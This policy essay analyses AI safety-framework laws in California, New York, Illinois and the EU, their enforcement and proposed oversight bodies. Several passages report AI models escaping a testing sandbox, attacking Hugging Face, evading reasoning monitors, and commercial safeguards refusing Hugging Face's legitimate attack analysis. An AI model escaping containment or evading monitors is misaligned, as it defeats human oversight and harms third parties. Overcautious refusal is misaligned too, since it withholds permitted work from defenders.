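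## Laws built on the AI frameworks

Since January 2026, California has been able to penalise a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union lets companies use a framework to show that they comply with its AI Act. Britain similarly gave legal force to PEGI's age ratings, but shops there have to follow ratings that someone else assigned, while the AI companies have to follow rules they wrote themselves.

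### Four sets of rules

The three American laws cover nearly the same companies. A developer must publish a framework if it has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table's sources are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the EU's AI Act.

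| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Signatories with the most capable models, though a summary may be enough |
| Is breaking it an offence? | Yes, a civil one | Yes, a civil one | Yes, the law requires compliance | Not in itself, but it may be evidence of a breach of the AI Act |
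| Who checks | A state office receives reports, and the Attorney General can sue | A new state office receives reports, and the Attorney General can sue | An independent auditor every year, and the Attorney General can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
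| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits only from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The EU's Code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding. A company that signs the Code promises to write a safety framework and follow it, and can then cite the Code as evidence that it manages risk as the Act requires. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

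The European penalty is the largest. A company with annual sales of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. California's maximum equals the largest fine the ESRB can impose on a game publisher. Take-Two lost much more than that over Hot Coffee, but only because shops stopped selling the game.

### How California enforces a company's own promises

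SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of model weights. It doesn't specify where a threshold should be or what a company must do when a model crosses it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose ..."

California's law makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons when they softened their wording in 2025, and would now have to give some. But the state cannot reject a company's reasons, so a company can still withdraw a burdensome promise as long as it does so before breaking it.

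This gives companies a reason to promise little, since breaking a precise limit can now lead to a fine as well as embarrassment. A separate rule partly offsets this by barring companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, whether or not the statements appear in the framework. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

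SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so it would not clearly protect a researcher who gave the same information to an organisation like METR.

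### What lawmakers removed

California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) adds that they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee attributes these changes to opponents' concerns.

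New York and Illinois made similar changes. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Daily Herald reports that amendments in Illinois clarified who could be an auditor and how to protect confidential information, addressing concerns from several groups, including Anthropic. Illinois legislators also postponed the law's main requirements by a year.

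These changes made the laws more acceptable to AI companies, but they are not clear evidence of regulatory capture, because the framework requirements apply only to large companies and so don't burden small rivals.

### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework for legal purposes. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026.

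OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary required by the EU's Code. OpenAI can therefore probably break a promise in its older Preparedness Framework without violating SB 53's rule on compliance. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking state law when it departed from the Preparedness Framework in February. OpenAI could now answer a similar accusation by saying that a different document is binding.

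The Preparedness Framework and the governance framework define the most dangerous level of skill at cyberattacks in almost the same words. The first calls it Critical, and the second calls it Tier 3.

Under the voluntary text, OpenAI committed to pause development of a Critical model while it worked out further protections. Under the legal text, it instead promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", which implies that OpenAI might stop work on other models, but it doesn't explicitly promise to. Its procedures also apply mainly to models it has released. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 therefore seems to have gone beyond anything it had promised regulators.

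Critics can fairly say that OpenAI has bound itself to less than it advertises on this point. Some of the other wording is also loose. For example, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input, and its lawyers oversee changes to the document.

OpenAI (2026) sees the division differently. When it published the new framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A good argument for keeping the documents separate is that if every sentence in a voluntary policy could lead to a fine, company lawyers would remove the most ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about the company's aims. The drawback is that officials cannot enforce the promises most likely to restrain a company.

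The legal text is weaker in some respects, but it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and the Preparedness Framework has no category for either. The companies' argument would be easier to accept if they moved voluntary promises into the legal text once they had shown they could keep them.

### The complaint about missing risk tiers

The Midas Project used the new document against OpenAI in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself, then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a risk tier for any of them.

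OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. It pointed to the safety reports published with its models and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

This defence is reasonable for cyberattack risks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which gives readers almost the same information as a Tier 3 rating would have, and SB 53 allows companies to put the required information in a larger safety report. OpenAI can also point out that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".

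The defence is much weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. SB 53 requires a company to summarise the risk assessments it carries out under its legal framework and their results. In the governance framework, a model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it performs complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. Readers therefore had an obvious reason to ask about its tier, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had assigned one or, if so, which.

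OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by adding a few lines to each safety report. In its governance framework, OpenAI calls the tiers for loss of control, except those related to AI self-improvement, "exploratory", so it may have been reluctant to publish a rating it did not trust. If so, it should not have put the tiers in a document that the law requires it to follow.

There is no known official ruling on the complaint. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has acted against OpenAI over a different matter.

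### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but that California concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Most of its definitions of such an incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could seriously hurt more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. Another definition covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

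Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing an earlier, broader bill. But legislators also narrowed SB 53, partly by requiring some incidents to be reported only if they caused actual harm. Hugging Face discovered the attack and told OpenAI, so under a stricter reporting rule the state might have learned of the attack sooner, but the rule would not have prevented it.

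California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quotes the Attorney General as "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

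Bonta has also sued OpenAI. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped their testing environment. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it strictly controlled such tests.

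The last allegation resembles the FTC's deception case against Take-Two. No court has yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true. If he wins, the general ban on unfair business practices may restrain AI companies more than the law written for them.

In November, four nonprofits tried the same route, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a court to order changes in the companies' conduct. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under California's SB 53, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the law, unlike those of New York and Illinois, does not expressly rule out private lawsuits.

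### How officials would know about a violation

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted many of these problems before the law took effect. The advocacy group objected that SB 53 gave the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first year has mostly borne this out, since it was a watchdog group that noticed the missing tiers and the victim who noticed the attack.

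*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that legislating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Its preferred solution is to let companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while officials check the companies' claims.

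The report acknowledges that California still has to build much of the second half. The state has to decide how detailed a framework should be, which companies the law should cover and how to sort through incident reports. The report also recommends that the state strengthen independent testing and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, which suggest that few people have the expertise officials need.

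In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a good argument against writing a capability threshold into law, but it doesn't rule out checking whether a company applied its own threshold, which officials can do without predicting where the technology is going.

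Illinois comes closest to providing outside verification. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer's compliance every year and explain any departure from the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send the report to the state. Levi and colleagues note that the auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Because the developer chooses and presumably pays the auditor, the check is not fully independent, but it is much stronger than the developer's own statement that it complied.

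California's reports will be less useful to outsiders. Companies send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Reports of critical safety incidents are also confidential. From January 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents. Nobody will be able to use this information to compare AI companies the way King and Lenox compared chemical companies using their published emissions.

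### The regulatory threat in December 2026

The state laws could lose much of their force if Congress overrides them. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would replace state rules on AI. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, notes that two earlier attempts to override state laws had failed in Congress. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

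The administration has also encouraged voluntary rules. By early October, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Meanwhile, the FTC was reportedly preparing to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. A company could reasonably conclude that the federal government would rather not regulate AI but might still punish developers after a serious incident.

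Some members of Congress want a federal regulator instead. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and all three would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in what they would add to that:

- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill would give the regulator this power without setting binding federal safety standards.
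- **The MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model harms outsiders through actions nobody intended. It would also let officials demand limits on how quickly capabilities grow.

None of the three has become law. Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican supporter, so the proposals are unlikely to pass under an administration that wants lighter rules. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

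On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, and was the first major AI company to ask for changes to it.

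The request may be sincere, since OpenAI had just seen what such a model could do, but it would also serve the company's interests. OpenAI was already paying for extra monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, and an amendment would make its competitors pay for it too. A narrow amendment might also satisfy legislators who would otherwise write a broader one. Under the regulatory-threat model, a company that expected stricter rules anyway would make such an offer.

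State rules may spread even if Congress doesn't act. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, which would in practice make the laws of California, New York and Illinois national. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar consensus forming around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

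Regulation is a much more concrete threat than it was when Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, but it mostly concerns disclosure. Some states already require companies to publish a framework and can penalise them for breaking it. No American law yet requires a framework to include a promise to stop, and a federal override could remove even the existing penalties.

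## How far the comparison between entertainment and AI holds

The simplest argument from entertainment to AI has two premises:

1. Industry codes held where a gatekeeper refused products that broke them.
2. AI companies sell directly to customers, so no gatekeeper can refuse their models.

Even if entertainment codes held where a gatekeeper refused violators, it doesn't follow that AI frameworks will not hold without one, because something else might make a code hold. That conclusion requires the stronger premise that codes held *only* where a gatekeeper refused violators. Computer games in the 1990s support this premise, since many publishers ignored ratings when nobody could keep an unlabelled game off the market.

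Some companies have restrained themselves without a gatekeeper. Dell never joined the Comics Code, and wholesalers still carried its comics, yet it published none of the horror that the code banned. Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that Microsoft, after an internal review of sensitive uses, once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But Dell had little interest in horror, and Microsoft could easily do without one product for the police. These cases show that a company may keep a rule unprompted when it gives up little by doing so.

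Nuclear operators followed costly rules without a gatekeeper, but a regulator could close their plants. A better premise is therefore that a costly rule needs someone outside the company who can make breaking it cost the company more than following it.

### Possible gatekeepers for AI

The second premise is too simple, because AI companies depend on many other businesses and on government.

| Possible gatekeeper | Could it refuse a model? | Would it want to? | Is it an AI developer or investor? |
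|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Yes, if the model runs on their computers | Rarely, because they earn money from it | The largest are both |
| Chip makers | Only by withholding chips for future models | Rarely | Nvidia finances OpenAI and reportedly develops models |
| App stores | Yes, for phone apps, but not for websites | Under political pressure | Google is both, while Apple is not a leading developer |
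| Large customers | Only for their own use | If the model serves them badly | Some are |
| Insurers | They could refuse cover | If they expect to pay for the damage | Mostly not |
| Government | Yes, as a buyer or by legal order | It depends on the administration | No, but it uses the models |

Cloud providers look most like the old cinema chains. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research arguing that these providers could keep records of AI use, check developers' claims and enforce rules. It rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling models in use, and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None would be adequate against a capable state running its own model.

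Financial incentives are a bigger obstacle than technology to a cloud company refusing an AI model. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to an April filing (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and Amazon sells Claude to its own business customers. If Amazon refused a Claude model, it would lose money as a host, a reseller and a shareholder.

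Companies can own the gatekeeper that enforces their industry's code, as the film studios owned the cinemas that shut out uncertified films. But the studios had also agreed to refuse each other's uncertified films, and a similar agreement among cloud providers could violate antitrust law.

Chip makers have the same conflict of interest. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described Nvidia as backing huge debts for OpenAI, which will buy Nvidia's chips in return. Chip makers also sell their chips before the model exists, so they would have to judge a developer's plans.

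Apple is the best example so far of an AI gatekeeper. In January 2026, users of the social network X were making sexual images of real people, including children, with xAI's Grok. Sen. Ron Wyden's office announced that three senators had urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. Apple found that both apps broke its guidelines, demanded a content moderation plan and rejected an update from xAI, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

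Apple made its threat privately, with mixed results. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a confusing series of changes to Grok, some of which users could easily bypass. Still, Apple's threat closely resembles what happened in comics, where campaigners pressured wholesalers, who in turn pressured publishers.

Apple could see what was wrong with the images, but it could not have told by looking at Grok whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Comics wholesalers did not have to judge content because they could check for a seal. AI has no equivalent mark, so even a willing gatekeeper would have trouble knowing which models to refuse.

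Insurers face this problem too. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that data on cybersecurity are proprietary and quickly go out of date. Insurers eventually made their customers safer, but mostly by requiring basic measures such as prompt software updates. They also struggle to cover catastrophes. The whole pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. An insurer might therefore make AI companies adopt ordinary security practices, but would have little reason to price a disaster far larger than its policy.

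The US government has shown that it can stop a model. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, reports that officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas also suggests that federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that meet approved standards. Losing federal sales would be a milder but more predictable penalty than export controls.

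Gatekeepers for AI do exist, so the second premise is false as stated. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because most gatekeepers profit from the models they would have to refuse, and none can easily tell which companies are keeping their promises.

### Whether a framework can outlast the threat of regulation

According to a second, political argument, companies keep a code while they expect regulation, and the code fades when legislators eventually lose interest. On this view, AI frameworks will last only as long as the threat of regulation does.

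The Production Code began to weaken soon after the courts limited film censorship, but game publishers kept their ratings after the Supreme Court removed most of the threat of regulation in 2011. The main difference is that the Production Code kept studios from making films that many adults would pay to see, whereas most games lose nothing by carrying a label. Console makers also still require one. A fading threat of regulation seems to endanger rules that companies want to break, but not rules that cost them little and that somebody else still finds useful.

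AI frameworks contain both kinds of rule. Publishing a risk report is a much smaller burden than halting development. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it added regular reports and dropped its promise to pause, as this comparison would predict. But one company's decision is weak evidence, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the change.

A commentary in ProMarket draws a more optimistic lesson from films. It proposes voluntary ratings for AI products, with categories such as "child-safe", and credits the success of film ratings to public accountability and the studios' concern for their reputations rather than to government coercion. This explanation omits the threat of local classification laws in 1968 and cinemas' refusal to show unrated films.

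Ratings might still help parents choose a chatbot. They would do much less to reduce catastrophic risks, because a label protects the person who reads it, and the victims of a weapon made with a model's help would not have chosen the model.

A code that works could also weaken the threat of legislation that keeps companies following it, as the law professor Aram Gavoor argues in a passage quoted in City Journal. The threat should return if companies drop the code, but legislators may be slow to notice if companies weaken it one promise at a time.

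The current threat of government action against AI companies is also hard to predict. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to show the government new models before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Lawfare, commenting on the delay of a similar draft, called voluntary measures the ceiling of the administration's policy, but the same administration made Anthropic disable a model.

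Such interventions support a framework only if companies can avoid them by following it. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic even though the company had one of the more detailed frameworks. That framework may have helped Anthropic in the later negotiations, but companies will have more reason to keep their promises if officials openly give better treatment to companies that keep them.

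### Dangers that nobody can see in advance

An AI company may not know what its own model can do, whereas anyone can watch a film and decide whether it breaks the rules. Even in the Hot Coffee case, where a game's publisher hid a scene from the raters, the publisher knew what it had made.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an example OpenAI gave in July 2026. The company was testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions, one of which was to post its results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. To do this, it spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in the sandbox. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured the risks of such long tasks. It paused its use of the model and developed new safeguards that look at a whole task, since each step might seem harmless by itself.

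A model can also become more capable after its developer has tested it. Ansari explains that users can get better results by running a model many times, letting it reason for longer or connecting it to other tools. In one illustration, a model trained with a hundredth of the usual computation matches a larger one by doing more work on each answer. The smaller model's training could fall below the 10²⁶ operations at which California's AI law starts to apply. A film's content does not change with the equipment used to show it, so one inspection before release is a much safer basis for a film code than for an AI framework.

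Mistakes in entertainment were mostly reversible. Take-Two could replace its discs, and comics publishers could let their first code collapse and write a better one six years later. But an AI company cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, or undo an epidemic. Thomas argues that rules for AI must therefore apply before release. Fines and lawsuits would be a weak deterrent, since a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage. Irreversibility is the most important difference between the industries, because several entertainment codes became effective only after years of failure.

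Restraint also costs an AI company more. Rating a boxed game costs a few thousand dollars, and a film studio that lost one film usually had dozens of others to sell. An AI company that pauses may fall behind on the models that bring in most of its revenue. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not accept lower returns. The two-week pause in some training that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 suggests that investors and suppliers will accept a short delay, though it doesn't show that they would accept a long one.

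### Foreign films and downloadable models

Both industries have also faced competition from products made outside their rules. Foreign films helped weaken the Production Code, but they needed cinemas willing to show them, whereas anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a downloadable model. Kahn reports that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

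Thomas proposes that American cloud providers and businesses be allowed to offer foreign models only if they meet domestic rules. A federal agency would keep a register of downloadable models that had passed its tests. Each business would also have to confirm that it had not weakened a model's safeguards. Thomas concedes that this would not stop a determined individual, but expects it to cover most use and much of the risk.

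That is plausible for ordinary accidents and careless businesses. It is less reassuring about weapons, because a person planning an attack has no reason to consult the register. Foreign models could also affect the frameworks directly. For example, a high-risk Chinese model without comparable safeguards could trigger OpenAI's escape clause. Film studios in the 1950s likewise became less willing to obey the Production Code when they saw other companies profit from ignoring it.

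### Reasons not to copy the old codes

The comparison so far assumes that a durable code is worth having. Many entertainment codes targeted doubtful harms and suppressed legitimate work. In its strictest years, Hollywood's code kept anti-Nazi films off the screen, and the Comics Code's staff objected to a story against racism. If fears about AI are similarly exaggerated, a strict and lasting framework could do more harm than a weak one.

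AI safeguards have already obstructed useful work. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack commands, according to the company's account in The Stack. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also reported the problem.

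Looser safeguards carry risks too. Soni and Singh point out that defensive security work is hard to distinguish from hacking, and that attackers have tricked models by pretending to be defenders. One compromise is to give trusted professionals more access. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its most capable model to a small group of defensive security partners, and it widened access in July after the federal government agreed. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, objects that every defender needs powerful models, "not just a few selected ones".

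The objection that the harm is doubtful is weaker for cyberattacks than for comics, because Hugging Face investigated a real attack by AI models. It has more force for biological weapons, where Anthropic found its own test results ambiguous. But it applies mainly to broad rules that nobody reviews. The Comics Code let its administrator reject anything against its "spirit and intent" and set no date for reconsidering the evidence. An AI code could ban much less, enforce those bans strictly and set a date for reviewing each threshold.

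### Proposed institutions

Several proposals would add features that the AI frameworks lack. Each would change who writes the rules, who checks compliance or what a violator loses.

| Proposal | Missing feature it would supply | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulatory body under government supervision | Shared rules and penalties for every leading company | Whether the body would be too lenient |
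| Independent standards board | Rules that companies cannot rewrite for themselves | Who would make companies follow them |
| Licensed private regulators | An outside judge of each model | How government would check the judges |
| Outside auditors | Verification of what companies report | Whether the rules are worth verifying |

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, is the usual model for the first proposal. Brokers must belong to it, pay for it and obey its rules, and it can bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

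Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick among those who favour the general idea.

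A compulsory body of this kind would hold Anthropic's American competitors to the same rules, which would address the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the promise to pause. If Congress granted an exemption, the body could also coordinate safety work without the usual antitrust risk.

The first version of Thomas's proposal, published in April, gave every AI company a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. Companies judging their rivals could have been as lenient as Hollywood's jury of producers, who let each other's films through. The July version gives independent members a majority of two or three, much like FINRA's board of 12 public and 10 industry members. Separate staff would test models, including those a company uses only internally.

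The July version also lets the supervising agency demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body doesn't respond adequately. Thomas explains that companies would rather draft the rules themselves. The agency's power would build a threat of regulation into the law, so the threat would no longer depend on whether legislators were paying attention.

FINRA's record is a reason for caution. Kahn reports that FINRA labelled no brokerages as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities disputes, thought at least 13 qualified. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's more than 3,000, which would make them easier to watch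 but give each one more influence.

Proponents also disagree about how soon the rules should bind. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants a clear plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory review, but Hassabis's essay sets no date. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A voluntary stage might help the testers learn, but it would lack the compulsion that makes FINRA effective, since brokers cannot work without FINRA.

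Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, distrusts any plan that lets a federal official make the final decision. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of almost all federal agencies. Thomas sees the same ruling as a reason to put a private board between the companies and the government. The board would give some protection, but an agency that approves its rules and budget could still pressure it. For now the question is hypothetical, because the White House's draft order for such a body has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

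Gadinis prefers the accounting model, in which an independent board writes standards and auditors check that companies follow them. The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The committee became independent only after the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it did. From 2001 the board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments, but not over the standards.

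A board that set AI safety standards would prevent a company from raising a threshold just as its model approached it. But the board would need backing similar to that of the international accounting standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use. It would also have to write standards for dangers that researchers cannot yet measure well.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in private regulators. As Gallagher summarises it, government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward the most lenient regulator if companies were free to choose, so the scheme would depend on how well government supervised the regulators. Thomas objects that government would have to run its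 own tests to supervise them, and so would duplicate much of their work.

California has adopted a milder version. CIO Dive reports that in September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law on independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the verification organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model exceeds the minimum requirements. The scheme begins on 1 January and is voluntary, as *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Senator Jerry McNerney's office confirms, so a company that expects to fail can choose not to take part.

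Outside auditors could start work soonest. Gallagher reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is beginning to build ways to check companies' claims. Other outsiders already test some models before release. Gadinis notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published the result, and that METR spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four companies. These arrangements mostly depend on an invitation from the company.

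Gallagher also warns that an audit is only as good as the standard it uses. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework it wrote for California's law, because the company designed that document to be easy to satisfy. But a credible audit against an independent standard could give AI a simple mark like the one comics wholesalers relied on. An insurer or a government buyer could then refuse an uncertified model without testing it.
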